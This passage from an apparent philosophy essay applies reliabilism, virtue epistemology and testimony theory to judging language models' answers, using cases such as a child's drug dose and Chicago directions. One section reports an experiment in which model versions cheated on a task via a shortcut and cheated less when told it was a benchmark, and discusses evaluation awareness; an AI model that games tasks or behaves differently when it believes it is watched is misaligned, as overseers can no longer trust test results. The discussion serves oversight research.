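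Lyons's own rule sorts processes by their algorithm, meaning the steps from input to output, and by any parameters that systematically change how those steps run. Whether the result is true isn't a parameter, because it doesn't affect the processing, so the rule avoids the collapse that defeated Beebe's. Adding two numbers to find their product is still one unreliable process, even when it gives the right answer for 2 × 2. But the classifier runs the same calculation on every picture, and the user does the same thing with every label, so Lyons's rule puts all the poses into one type. If every possible pose counts, the user's belief about the upright bus is unjustified.

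Lyons was writing about human minds, but his rule helps list what can change in a language model. A developer can have the model reason for longer before it answers, alter its standing instructions, connect it to a search engine or change how the software samples tokens. Each change affects the processing, so by Lyons's standard each can create a new process type. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that an error rate measured under one configuration holds under another.

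### Whether only reliabilists have this problem

Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody’s problem*, argues that critics of reliabilism also need a solution to the generality problem. In his main example, a doctor called Sandra must judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple decision tree that she knows is more reliable than doctors' own judgement. Its three questions are whether the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was above 91, whether he is older than 62.5, and whether he has an abnormally fast heartbeat. The tree classifies him as low risk, and she believes that he is.

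Sandra's belief seems justified because she knows the tree's record and knows that she used the tree. An internalist would presumably agree, since Sandra can find these reasons on reflection. But her judgement also belongs to many other process types, some of them unreliable, and the internalist has to explain why the tree's record is the one that matters.

Sandra's choice to rely on the tree isn't enough. In Bishop's example, Paula balances her chequebook from noon to 4:55, doing a few thousand simple calculations. In the next five minutes she forms some absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends them by saying that they belong to a highly reliable type, the beliefs she forms between noon and five. She is right that the type is reliable, but that gives her no reason for optimism.

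Conee (2013) answers Bishop in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Matheson also denies that evidentialism, the view that justification depends on the believer's evidence, faces a parallel problem. Perhaps some forms of internalism can avoid the problem. But an overseer can't avoid it, because she is in Sandra's position whenever she cites a test score as a reason to rely on a model. She needs some assurance that the score isn't like Paula's, with thousands of easy questions making up for a few hard ones.

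### Counting only similar cases

Buijsman proposes keeping the type broad but measuring its reliability over fewer cases. To judge the label on a picture of an upright bus, we look at how the classifier does on pictures that differ from it in modest, plausible ways. These include a bus seen from slightly further to the left, but not a bus tumbling through the air. We also restrict the cases by content, counting only those in which the classifier outputs "school bus" or something close to it, or should have done so, which brings in the buses it missed.

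He adds two safeguards. First, the range of cases must be reasonably wide. This rules out multiplying by adding, which gives the right answer for 2 × 2 but the wrong one for a similar case, 2 × 3. Second, the reliability must not be accidental, and it isn't if developers trained the system on cases like these.

This fits the way people use such systems. A classifier's failures on upside-down buses would be a strange reason to distrust its label for an upright one. But the proposal doesn't guarantee that the user is justified. If a tilt of eight degrees counts as a modest change, the range of modest changes may include some of the classifier's errors, and whether it includes too many depends on where we set its limit.

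Someone therefore has to say what counts as similar. Engineers have formulas for this. For loan applications, a program can compare two applicants on age, income and other features, and add up the differences:

distance(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / sₖ

Here xₖ and x′ₖ are the two applicants' values for feature k, and sₖ measures how much that feature usually varies, so that a gap of a few pounds in income doesn't outweigh a gap of twenty years in age. Somebody still has to choose the features, which is harder for questions in ordinary language. A question about a child who weighs 14 kilograms and one about a child who weighs 41 kilograms contain the same digits, but if the dose is proportional to weight, the correct answers differ almost threefold. It's also possible for two questions to have the same dose as their correct answer even though they share hardly any words.

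Neither the system's history nor its designers' intentions can settle which process is being judged. Peter Graham holds that a process should be reliable in normal circumstances, which are those in which it acquired its function. For a classifier, that suggests pictures like the ones in its training data. Buijsman objects that training data can leave out normal cases, such as a stop sign with tape on it. As for intentions, a system may do less than its designers hoped, or more, as when GPT-3, an early large language model, turned out to be good at many tasks that its makers hadn't expected.

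This answer to the generality problem is incomplete, because it replaces the problem of choosing a type of process with the problem of choosing a measure of similarity. That matters less for an overseer, who only needs a measure for a particular use, and there are often people who know which differences matter for that use. A children's pharmacist can tell her that weight and kidney function affect a dose and that the child's name doesn't. The overseer should choose the measure before she sees the test results. Otherwise she could choose one that includes the model's successes and leaves out its failures.

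### A child's dose

This example and its figures are invented. A nurse asks a language model how many millilitres of an antibiotic syrup to give a child who weighs 14 kilograms. The model answers 7, which is correct. The hospital lets staff rely on a process that is right at least 90% of the time. That standard is lax for drug doses, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The hospital has tested the model on 10,000 questions of all kinds and has also asked it the nurse's exact question 100 times.

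| Process type | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Reaches 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering any question | 10,000 | 9,600 | 96% | Yes |
| Answering a medical question | 2,000 | 1,860 | 93% | Yes |
| Answering a question about a drug dose | 400 | 352 | 88% | No |
| Answering a question about a child's dose | 100 | 71 | 71% | No |
| Answering this exact question | 100 | 99 | 99% | Yes |

The nurse's single answer belongs to all five types. Whether it came from a reliable process depends on the row, and the verdict changes twice between the top row and the bottom one.

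The top row is nearly useless for judging the model's answers about children's doses. If the model had got every question about them wrong, its overall score would have fallen only from 96% to 95.3%. A company that advertised the overall score to a children's ward would be making much the same argument as Paula.

The bottom row comes close to Feldman's single case, although it looks like the most relevant row. It shows that the model nearly always answers 7, so that answer wasn't a fluke of sampling. But the hospital could call those answers correct only because it already knew the dose, in which case it didn't need the model to be reliable. If it hadn't known the dose, it would have seen only that the model answered "7" 99 times out of 100, and a model that misplaced the decimal point every time would look just as consistent.

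The row for children's doses is probably the best guide. Pharmacists can explain in advance why those questions differ from questions about adults, and there are enough of them to give a rough estimate. With 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 80%, whereas the overall figure is accurate to within half a percentage point. If the hospital narrowed the type to antibiotic syrups for toddlers with kidney disease, it might have three questions left. Narrower types tend to be more relevant to the case but harder to measure, so two careful reviewers could reasonably disagree about how narrow the type should be.

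These figures describe the model's answers. The nurse's belief comes from a longer process that includes whatever she does before accepting an answer. Suppose she checks each answer against a weight chart, and rejects 22 of the 29 wrong answers about children's doses and none of the right ones. Then 71 of the 78 answers she accepts are correct, or 91%. Her way of forming beliefs meets the hospital's standard, although the model does not. A colleague who accepts every answer from the same model would be right 71% of the time.

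### Matching the test to the use

A process certificate that gives only the model's name and a score is therefore incomplete. It must also specify the process type: the kind of question, the model's version and configuration, and what the user must do before acting on an answer. The hospital's certificate might cover one version of the model, with fixed instructions, used by nurses who ask about antibiotic syrups for children, give the child's weight in kilograms and check the answer against a chart.

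The hospital must test the same type of process that it uses. Test questions are often complete and neatly written. If nurses on a night shift enter half a sentence and forget the patient's weight, they are using a process that nobody has measured, even though the software is the same. An overseer can reduce this gap by building the test from real questions collected on the ward.

The gap can also appear later if the world changes while the model stays the same, which engineers call concept drift. When the covid-19 pandemic began, people bought far more hand gel and face masks, and systems that predicted demand from earlier purchases became badly inaccurate. The hospital's model could go wrong in the same way. If the manufacturer doubled the strength of the syrup, the correct volume for the child would fall from 7 millilitres to 3.5, and a model that still answered 7 would be recommending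 twice the correct dose. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date, or a list of changes that require a new test.

New versions of a model raise the opposite problem, since the system changes while the questions stay the same. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat by taking a shortcut. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7% in version 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in version 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. Still, anyone who concluded from tests of version 5.1 that telling a model about a test makes little difference would have been wrong about version 5.2.

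The experiment also suggests that a test score may not carry over to use even when the version and the questions are the same. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, from evaluation invariance, how far it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, then answering in a test and answering in use are different process types.

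Awareness doesn't by itself make a test worthless, because a model could recognise every test and behave the same in all of them. An overseer needs to know how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction. Anthropic reports that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, another of its models, evidence from the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how such awareness changed the model's behaviour, which seems a fair criticism.

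How much this matters depends on what the certificate covers. A model that cheats less when it recognises a test will look better behaved than it is. There is less reason to expect that recognising a test would change the model's answer to a question with a correct answer, such as what dose to give a child. An overseer can avoid relying on that assumption by having a pharmacist check a random sample of the answers nurses receive on the ward, since those come from the process in use. But a nurse may already have given the dose by the time the pharmacist finds an error.

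## A stranger's directions in Chicago: whose ability explains the correct answer?

The nurse who checked each dose against a weight chart formed more accurate beliefs than she would have by relying on the model alone, so part of the credit for their accuracy is hers. Process reliabilists treat her checking as one more part of the process that produced her beliefs. Virtue epistemologists care whose ability made the beliefs accurate, because they take knowledge to be success through ability.

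### The archer

Ernest Sosa, who started contemporary virtue epistemology in the early 1980s, compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains, he calls a shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shot competently, and apt if it hit the target because she shot competently. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, for example if one gust of wind blows a competently shot arrow off course and a second gust blows it back onto the target.

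A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from the believer's competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief. In Gettier's example, Smith's good reasoning about the coins explains why he had his belief, but not why it was true. Sosa denies that knowledge has to be safe, because an apt belief could still easily have been false. Similarly, a good archer's shot can be apt even if she narrowly avoided drinking something that would have ruined her aim.

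A competence is a stable disposition to succeed at a kind of task under suitable conditions. Sosa divides a complete competence into skill, shape and situation. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, illustrates these with eyesight, where the skill is vision. The viewer is in good shape if she is awake, sober and wearing her glasses, and well situated if the light is good and nothing blocks her view. Someone asleep in a dark room still has the skill but can't use it. According to *Sosa’s Epistemology in Perspective*, which conditions count as suitable depends partly on when a society values good performance, which is why people don't call someone's eyesight poor for failing in the dark.

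We can describe a language model in the same way. Its skill lies in its trained weights, its shape in the settings and instructions it runs under, and its situation in the question and documents it receives. If a good translation model fails because the software cut off half the contract, the fault is in its situation, and retraining it would waste money.

Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge, which Hila thinks models lack, also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. If K(p) means that someone has animal knowledge of p, and K⁺(p) that she has reflective knowledge of it, then in his 2007 version:

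K⁺(p) ↔ K(K(p))

Someone knows "full well" when this second belief also guides the first. In Brogaard's example, a person who sees a car at dusk can safely judge that it is a car, but should suspend judgement about whether it is black, because dark blue cars look black at that hour.

Researchers have looked for something like this in models. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic, and nothing else. A model with no grasp of how much it knew would stop too soon or start inventing things. Every model tested could do the task once it was large enough. By contrast, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no evidence that models could consult their own knowledge of grammar. Their answers to grammar questions diverged from the patterns they followed when writing. These models are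 old by now, and the second study acknowledges that larger ones might do better. A model could also pass the first test without reflective knowledge, since knowing how many facts it has learned is different from knowing that it learned them competently.

### Credit and motive

John Greco, another virtue epistemologist, holds that to say someone knows something is to give her credit for getting it right. On his early account, she deserves the credit if her reliable abilities are the most salient part of the explanation for her true belief. Salience depends on what is unusual and what interests us. If a tiger wanders into an apartment building and the residents panic, we blame the tiger and not their fear of tigers, although the panic required both.

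Linda Zagzebski requires more than ability. She defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person", which includes a motive and reliable success in achieving its aim. Open-mindedness can therefore be a virtue, but good eyesight can't. She points out that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. She concludes that reliability can't be what makes knowledge better than mere true belief, and that the extra value must come from the knower's own conduct.

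If Zagzebski is right, a model could know something only if it were motivated to find the truth. Training can make a model answer correctly more often, but whether this gives it a motive is as disputed as whether it has beliefs. The requirement also seems too strong for simple cases. A man who notices that the lights have gone out knows they have, whether or not he cares about the truth.

### Morris and the passerby

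In *Knowledge and credit*, Jennifer Lackey (2008) argues that people know many things for which they deserve no such credit. In her main example, Morris has just arrived at the train station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower, now the Willis Tower. He asks the first adult who passes. She happens to have lived in Chicago all her life and tells him, correctly, that the tower is two blocks east. He believes her without hesitation.

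Morris now seems to know where the tower is. But the passerby's knowledge of the city explains why Morris's belief is true, and all Morris did was ask an adult. Lackey poses a dilemma. If credit requires a large contribution from the believer, people in Gettier cases don't get it, but neither does Morris. If a small contribution is enough, Morris deserves credit, but so do many people in Gettier cases, who often contribute more to their true beliefs than he does.

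Wayne Riggs replies that Morris doesn't know, because he picked a stranger at random and accepted whatever she said. Riggs thinks that if somebody then asked Morris the way, Morris shouldn't simply tell them. Lackey answers that Morris isn't that gullible, since he wouldn't have believed a drunk or someone who told him that the Sears Tower was in France. She adds that Riggs's standard would rule out a great deal of ordinary knowledge. If the woman in the next seat on a plane says that her name is Amanda and that she is a nurse, hardly anyone could tell whether she was lying, yet we normally think we have learned her name. Lackey seems to me right about what people count as knowledge, and that is a reason to doubt Riggs's reply.

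Greco replies that Morris deserves credit for his ability to tell good sources from bad ones. Lackey grants that Morris can rule out toddlers and drunks, but this doesn't explain how he got the right location. An ability to tell a knowledgeable resident from a confident liar would explain it, but Morris doesn't have that ability. Lackey accepts, however, that someone who researches a doctor's record before taking her advice earns some of the credit.

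Sosa says that Morris deserves partial credit, just as a quarterback who throws a touchdown pass deserves some of the credit for his team's success. Lackey objects that people in Gettier cases can deserve partial credit too. In one such case, Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. After the first day her roommate secretly deletes a negation sign, and after the second the roommate adds one elsewhere. The two changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Her careful work deserves much of the credit, but she doesn't know that the conclusion is true.

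The two cases seem to differ in that Isabella needed a coincidence, whereas the passerby's knowledge led directly to Morris's belief. This fits well with Greco's later theory, in which he treats knowledge passed from speaker to hearer as an achievement of both acting together, so Morris's own share can be small. But acting together requires two agents who cooperate, and it is doubtful whether a language model can be one.

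### Four candidates for the credit

Suppose Morris asks a language model on his phone instead, and it correctly answers "two blocks east". The credit could go to the model, its developers, the people who wrote its training text or Morris himself. We can test each claim by varying what that party contributes and checking whether the answers stay correct.

A lifelong resident could also tell Morris how to get back to the station or avoid a closed street, but someone who had merely overheard the words "two blocks east" could not. If the model handles such variations, its own ability probably explains the first answer. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have what the philosopher Martin Davies calls tacit knowledge. Roughly, this means that one structure inside the system causes a whole pattern of correct responses, whereas memorised answers would each have a separate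 cause. Researchers can look for such structures by altering a model's internal states.

A model can also have an ability that its answers don't reveal. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions that a model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts, although it ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate. On Sosa's view, none of those attempts was apt, because an apt answer must be correct. Still, a developer who knew about the hidden ability might fix how the software picks answers before trying to teach the model more facts.

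If the model is repeating its training text, the people who wrote that text deserve the credit. Suppose a guidebook had misprinted "east" as "west". If a model trained on that edition would have sent Morris west, then the guidebook's author deserves the credit for his going the right way. Developers can run this test on small models by changing the training text, but repeating it for every answer of a large model would cost far too much. When thousands of texts agree, the credit is spread across many writers, most of whom never met.

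The developers' claim to credit is strongest where they deliberately trained the model to give correct directions and checked that it did. Comparing versions with and without that training would show how much it helped. But the developers' work can explain why a model is good at directions while the model's own ability explains a particular answer. Similarly, evolution explains why people can see, but a woman's own eyesight explains why she is right about the bus in front of her. A memorised answer is more like an innate belief, which Lackey uses as another counterexample. If natural selection gave someone a true belief ready-made, she would hardly deserve credit for it.

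Morris's own contribution depends on which answers he would have rejected. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, offers a simple formula. Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are true, and let *b* be the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The share of true answers among those he believes is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

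If the model is right 60% of the time and the user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers he believes are true. If he does no better than a coin toss, his judgement doesn't raise the share above 60%. Even at 90% accuracy, he rejects a tenth of the true answers. With a model that is right 99% of the time, he would reject eleven true answers for every false one he caught.

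Several parties can pass these tests at once, and, as Greco's tiger suggests, which one seems most important depends on what we want to explain. An overseer wants to know which contributions she has to keep in place. If the accuracy comes from a guidebook, for example, she should ask what happens when the streets change.

### Speakers who don't know

Morris may be able to learn the way even if the model doesn't know it. Many philosophers have thought that a hearer can't gain knowledge from a speaker's testimony unless the speaker has that knowledge. Lackey's well-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher who teaches evolutionary theory because she thinks it is her duty, though she doesn't believe it. Her pupils come to know that humans evolved from earlier species, but Stella doesn't know it, since knowledge requires belief.

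In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel report the objection that somebody earlier in the chain still knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the biologists whose books Stella read presumably did. This objection does not apply to Lackey's example of a consistent liar, Bertha. After a brain injury and an operation, Bertha almost always mistakes one kind of animal for another, and almost always lies about what she thinks she saw. When she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse and says it was a deer. Lackey holds that a hearer can learn from Bertha that there was a deer, even though nobody knew it before. Bertha's two faults cancel out nearly every time, unlike the pranks on Isabella's proof, so what she says is reliable.

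A model without beliefs would be like Stella when it repeats what biologists wrote, and more like Bertha when it works out something nobody had written down. On Lackey's account, the hearer must also be alert to signs that something is wrong and have at least minimal reasons to accept what he hears. Morris has spent his life learning how people behave when strangers ask for directions, but he can't infer much from that about how a model goes wrong. He may need to learn this separately before he can gain knowledge from one.

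### Reading an instrument or taking someone's word

Lackey wouldn't call this testimony, because she reserves the term for what we learn from persons. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that such restrictions assume a testifier must intend to tell us something, be answerable for it, and be someone we can trust and not merely rely on. We merely rely on a thermometer, so if it is wrong we are disappointed but don't feel betrayed.

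The alternative is to treat a model as an instrument. According to Iizuka, Sosa thinks that a belief based on an instrument is justified if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user doesn't assume this arbitrarily, for example because she has seen it work many times or heard from others that it works. Instruments usually give a number or a pointer's position, though, while a model gives sentences. Elizabeth Fricker's example of a recorded announcement at a railway station falls in between. Fricker calls it "fake testimony", but a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated has no less reason to believe that the train leaves at noon.

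Iizuka suggests looking at how the user treats the output. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally concludes that it is about 1:55, because she allows for the clock's error. A user who takes a model's answer at face value is treating the model as a testifier, while one who reads "two blocks east" as "probably nearby, to the east" is treating it as an instrument, like the clock. An overseer can train users to treat a model as an instrument, but only if she can tell them what kinds of error to allow for.

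### Whether a model can assert anything

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two conditions for making an assertion. The first is that the system's outputs have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their purpose is to be true or informative. A model that has only been pretrained fails this condition because its outputs' only function is to be probable text. A model that developers have trained further to give correct answers may meet it.

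The second condition is that the people a system deals with must be able to sanction it. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, this requires that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but its users haven't sanctioned it, because nothing is bad for a thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of the chatbots they considered, since there is little reason to believe that these systems are conscious or care about anything.

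Perhaps the developer makes the assertion through the model. Williams and Bayne discuss Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. He is responsible for the request she makes. They object that in such cases it is normally clear who is behind the words. A developer doesn't decide what the model will tell Morris and will probably never hear about it. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are proto-asserters, somewhere between a thermometer and an adult speaker.

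An overseer can hold a company accountable for its model's mistakes without settling this question, because the company can lose money and its licence even if the model can't lose anything. The certificate can therefore name the company, provided it has agreed to bear the cost of errors and is able to correct them.

### Judging a model that cites its sources

Users still have to decide which answers to believe. The strategies that Magnus reviews, five in all, work badly for chatbots:

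- **Authority.** A reader can trust an established source, but a chatbot can invent the sources it appeals to. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited non-existent cases from ChatGPT, which had assured one of them that the cases were in legal databases.
- **Style.** People who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not what it writes is true.
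- **Plausibility.** A reader can reject absurd claims, but a plausible one might be a guess that the chatbot presents as fact.
- **Known answers.** A reader can test a source on what she already knows. When Magnus tried this, ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about risk in science quite well and then get a closely related thesis completely wrong.
- **Comparison.** Asking several chatbots adds little, and a reader who consults other sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

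Magnus's examples come from 2023, and he remarks that proper citation requires looking things up in a database. Many systems now search for documents and link to them. This partly restores authority and comparison, because a reader who opens the links can check who wrote each page and whether the pages agree. With such links, the lawyers would soon have discovered that their cases didn't exist. Magnus also asks why anyone would consult the chatbot at all, and search gives them a reason, since finding the right page is often most of the work.

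A link helps much less if nobody opens it. A model can cite a real case that doesn't support its point, and a list of references makes an answer look careful whether or not they support it. The model also chooses the pages, so three that agree may all have copied the same mistake. Readers who check the pages learn mainly from them and use the model to find them, but anyone who doesn't check is still relying on the model and needs to know how often its citations support its claims. An overseer can measure this for a particular system by opening a random sample of its links and comparing the pages with the claims.

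## A chatbot's answer about a Japanese garden: does the model know, and does its user?

A tourist who never opens the links in a chatbot's answer relies on the chatbot alone for what it tells her. In the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a chatbot that correctly says the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama, a city in western Japan. Paul argues that the model has "instrumental knowledge" of this, a term she and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim introduced in 2024 for knowledge that comes from using next-word generation as an instrument.

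Paul revises the conditions of the traditional definition. On her account, the model has instrumental knowledge that the garden is in Okayama if:

- the garden is in Okayama;
- the model has an instrumental belief that it is;
- a reliable process produced that belief.

The second condition requires less than an ordinary belief, and may require very little. If any state that leads the model to answer "Okayama" is an instrumental belief, then DeepSeek-V3 had an instrumental belief about Adam Kalai's birthday each time it invented a date. The third condition therefore has to rule out most of the answers that aren't knowledge. Paul accepts that models are unreliable in some contexts and lack instrumental knowledge there.

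This gives sensible verdicts on the garden and the birthday, but someone still has to specify the context. Tokyo has a garden with nearly the same name, Koishikawa Korakuen, and a model could be reliable about famous Japanese gardens and still confuse the two. An answer can also meet all three conditions and still be right by luck. Suppose the tourist mentions that she is staying in Okayama, and the model would have placed any garden she named in that city. Its answer is true, and its record on gardens may be excellent, but it is right this time only because the garden happens to be in the city she mentioned. An overseer could discover this by changing the city in the question.

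### Whether the model believes anything

Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson replied to Yildirim and Paul in 2024 that language models don't know anything. They objected that the proposal treats a model as an agent, and that predicting something doesn't amount to understanding what causes it. On a view like theirs, the chatbot doesn't know where the garden is, even if its answer is correct.

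At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge in the full sense. They start from what anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and argue that answering implies knowledge and knowledge implies belief. They reject arguments that start from the details of the computation, such as that a model is just a next-word predictor. They also don't think invented answers show that a model isn't an agent, since people who make things up and get things wrong are still agents.

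Answering a question doesn't necessarily mean knowing the answer. A quiz contestant who guesses "Okayama" has answered the question, but she doesn't know the answer. Perhaps a system that answers well across many subjects must know a good deal, but we can't tell from that which of its answers it knows and which it guessed.

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Pritchard (2026) argues that models don't believe anything because they imitate human reasoning without understanding the language they produce. Part of his evidence is that changing a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, can make a system completely misdescribe a picture. He concludes that the system doesn't see the picture as we do. That seems right, but an octopus doesn't see as we do either, and it may still have beliefs about where a crab is.

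Even if Pritchard is right that the model doesn't know where the garden is, the tourist might still learn it from the model. Pritchard says that the pupils of Lackey's creationist teacher should rely on what she tells them about evolution, although she doesn't believe it. So he needs a separate argument about the tourist.

### Five definitions and a survey

Part of the disagreement is about what "know" means. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions from philosophers and wrote a version of each for language models. They asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, to rate the definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

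| Knowledge is | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in a true claim and everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in a true claim, and a rationale for it that people can inspect | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that can't be analysed further | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
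| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue | Belief in a true claim, caused only by aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | Probably being right about the claim and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The same answer can count as knowledge under one definition and not under another. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't. The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by the first definition the model didn't know that they are. It did know by the second, because it could explain the classification in sound steps, and by the fifth, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right. The first definition is so strict that people would know very little by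 it, since hardly anyone believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

Most of the philosophers (54%) said that language models don't know things now, and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). These are the opinions of roughly 90 people about the models of 2024, so the exact percentages matter little. The more interesting result is that both groups liked the virtue definition, since there is no agreed way to test it on a model.

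### Lottery tickets and fake barns

None of the five definitions mentions safety, on which Pritchard's argument about the user depends. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Someone knows something only if her belief, formed as it was, could not easily have been false.
2. Generative AI can easily give false answers, even though most of its answers are true.
3. So a belief could easily have been false if its only basis is that generative AI said so.
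4. Therefore nobody gains knowledge just by trusting generative AI.

Pritchard explains safety with a lottery. Before hearing the result, a woman concludes from the long odds that her ticket has lost. She is right, and this way of forming beliefs would almost never mislead her. But Pritchard says she doesn't know that she has lost, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because the paper takes care to print the right numbers.

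Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and the paper misprints one result in 100,000. A reader who doesn't find her number in the paper is wrong only if she won and the paper misprinted her number, which happens about once in a trillion times. The paper gives her a lower probability of error as well as a safer belief, so a football score is a better comparison. Someone who reads yesterday's score in the same paper will be wrong once in 100,000 times, a hundred times as often as the woman who trusts the odds. Yet most people would say that the football fan knows the score and that the woman doesn't know she has lost. A very low probability of error therefore doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge.

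Another standard example was published by Goldman in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the country and sees a real barn in good light. He doesn't know that the area is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road. His belief that he sees a barn is true, but it isn't safe, since he could easily have looked at a façade and believed the same thing. Many philosophers say he doesn't know that it is a barn. Sosa defended a safety condition on knowledge in 1999 but later dropped it. On his later view, Henry's belief is apt, because it is true thanks to Henry's competence at recognising barns.

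A belief can also be safe without being apt. In a 2012 example of Pritchard's, a man called Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer whose readings fluctuate at random. Someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature matches the reading whenever Temp looks. His beliefs couldn't easily be false, but his ability doesn't explain why they are true.

Both kinds of case could arise with a chatbot. A model that is good at extracting facts from web pages might happen to retrieve the one genuine page about a garden among dozens of forgeries. Its answer would be apt but unsafe. In the other case, a filter might check every location a poor model gives against a database and correct any errors before the user sees them. The user's beliefs would then be safe, although the model has no competence. The user has little reason to care about the model's incompetence, but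 a developer who plans to remove the filter has good reason to.

### Two parachutes

Pritchard also argues that people want the devices they trust to be safe, not merely reliable. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump, and he says nobody would trust it. In his view, skydivers carry a reserve so that they couldn't easily be left without a working parachute, not because the main one is unreliable.

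But a reserve also makes failure much less likely. If each parachute fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, both fail on 0.01% of jumps. Even with a parachute that works 99% of the time, someone who made 100 jumps without a reserve would have about a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Probability alone explains why skydivers want a reserve, so the example doesn't show that they also care about safety.

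To separate the two, we need two parachutes with the same failure rate. Suppose one barely opens when it works, and fails on one jump in a hundred. The other opens firmly, but a careless packer tangles it one time in a hundred. A skydiver who was certain of both rates would have no reason to prefer either. In practice she would probably choose the second, because a parachute that barely opens in calm air might fail far more often in a strong wind.

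So even someone who cares only about failure rates should pay attention to near misses, because they suggest that the measured rate may not hold in new conditions. An overseer can look for them by asking a model the same question many times. If it answers "Okayama" in 52 runs out of 100 and "Tokyo" in the other 48, a single-run test may well have recorded a success, but a small change in the wording could turn that success into an error. Such an error is much less likely if all 100 runs agree.

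### Whether errors on other topics matter

Pritchard's main evidence that generative AI could easily be wrong is that models invent facts and even sources. He attributes this to "epistemic indifference", a phrase he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. Models usually give true answers because they imitate experts, but they are not trying to be accurate, so they will also give false answers "in surprising ways".

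The garden couldn't easily have been somewhere else, so the sentence "Koraku-en is in Okayama" couldn't easily have been false. But the tourist might easily have received and believed a different answer. Whether her belief is safe depends on which other answers we count. She might have worded the question differently, asked on another day, or asked about the garden in Tokyo or a stranger's birthday. The generality problem arises for safety as well as for reliability, because which answers count depends on how we describe her method. The invented birthdays seem to count against her if her method is to believe any chatbot's answer, but they don't if it is to believe this chatbot about famous places.

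The barn case suggests a way to choose. The façades matter because they are on Henry's road and he can't tell them from barns. Façades in Wisconsin wouldn't stop a driver in Devon from knowing that she had seen a barn. A tourist who asks about famous gardens and obscure teahouses on the same afternoon, and believes every answer, is in much the same position as Henry. If she relies on the chatbot only for famous places, its invented answers about teahouses needn't make her beliefs unsafe.

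Pritchard could reply that the errors are surprising, so nobody can predict where they will occur. He would be right if models often misplaced famous gardens for no apparent reason. But that doesn't follow from the fact that models invent birthdays, and an overseer can test it.

There is some evidence that fragility depends on the topic. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to estimate how strongly a model supports a claim P, both alone and given some other claim x. They define the stability of P as

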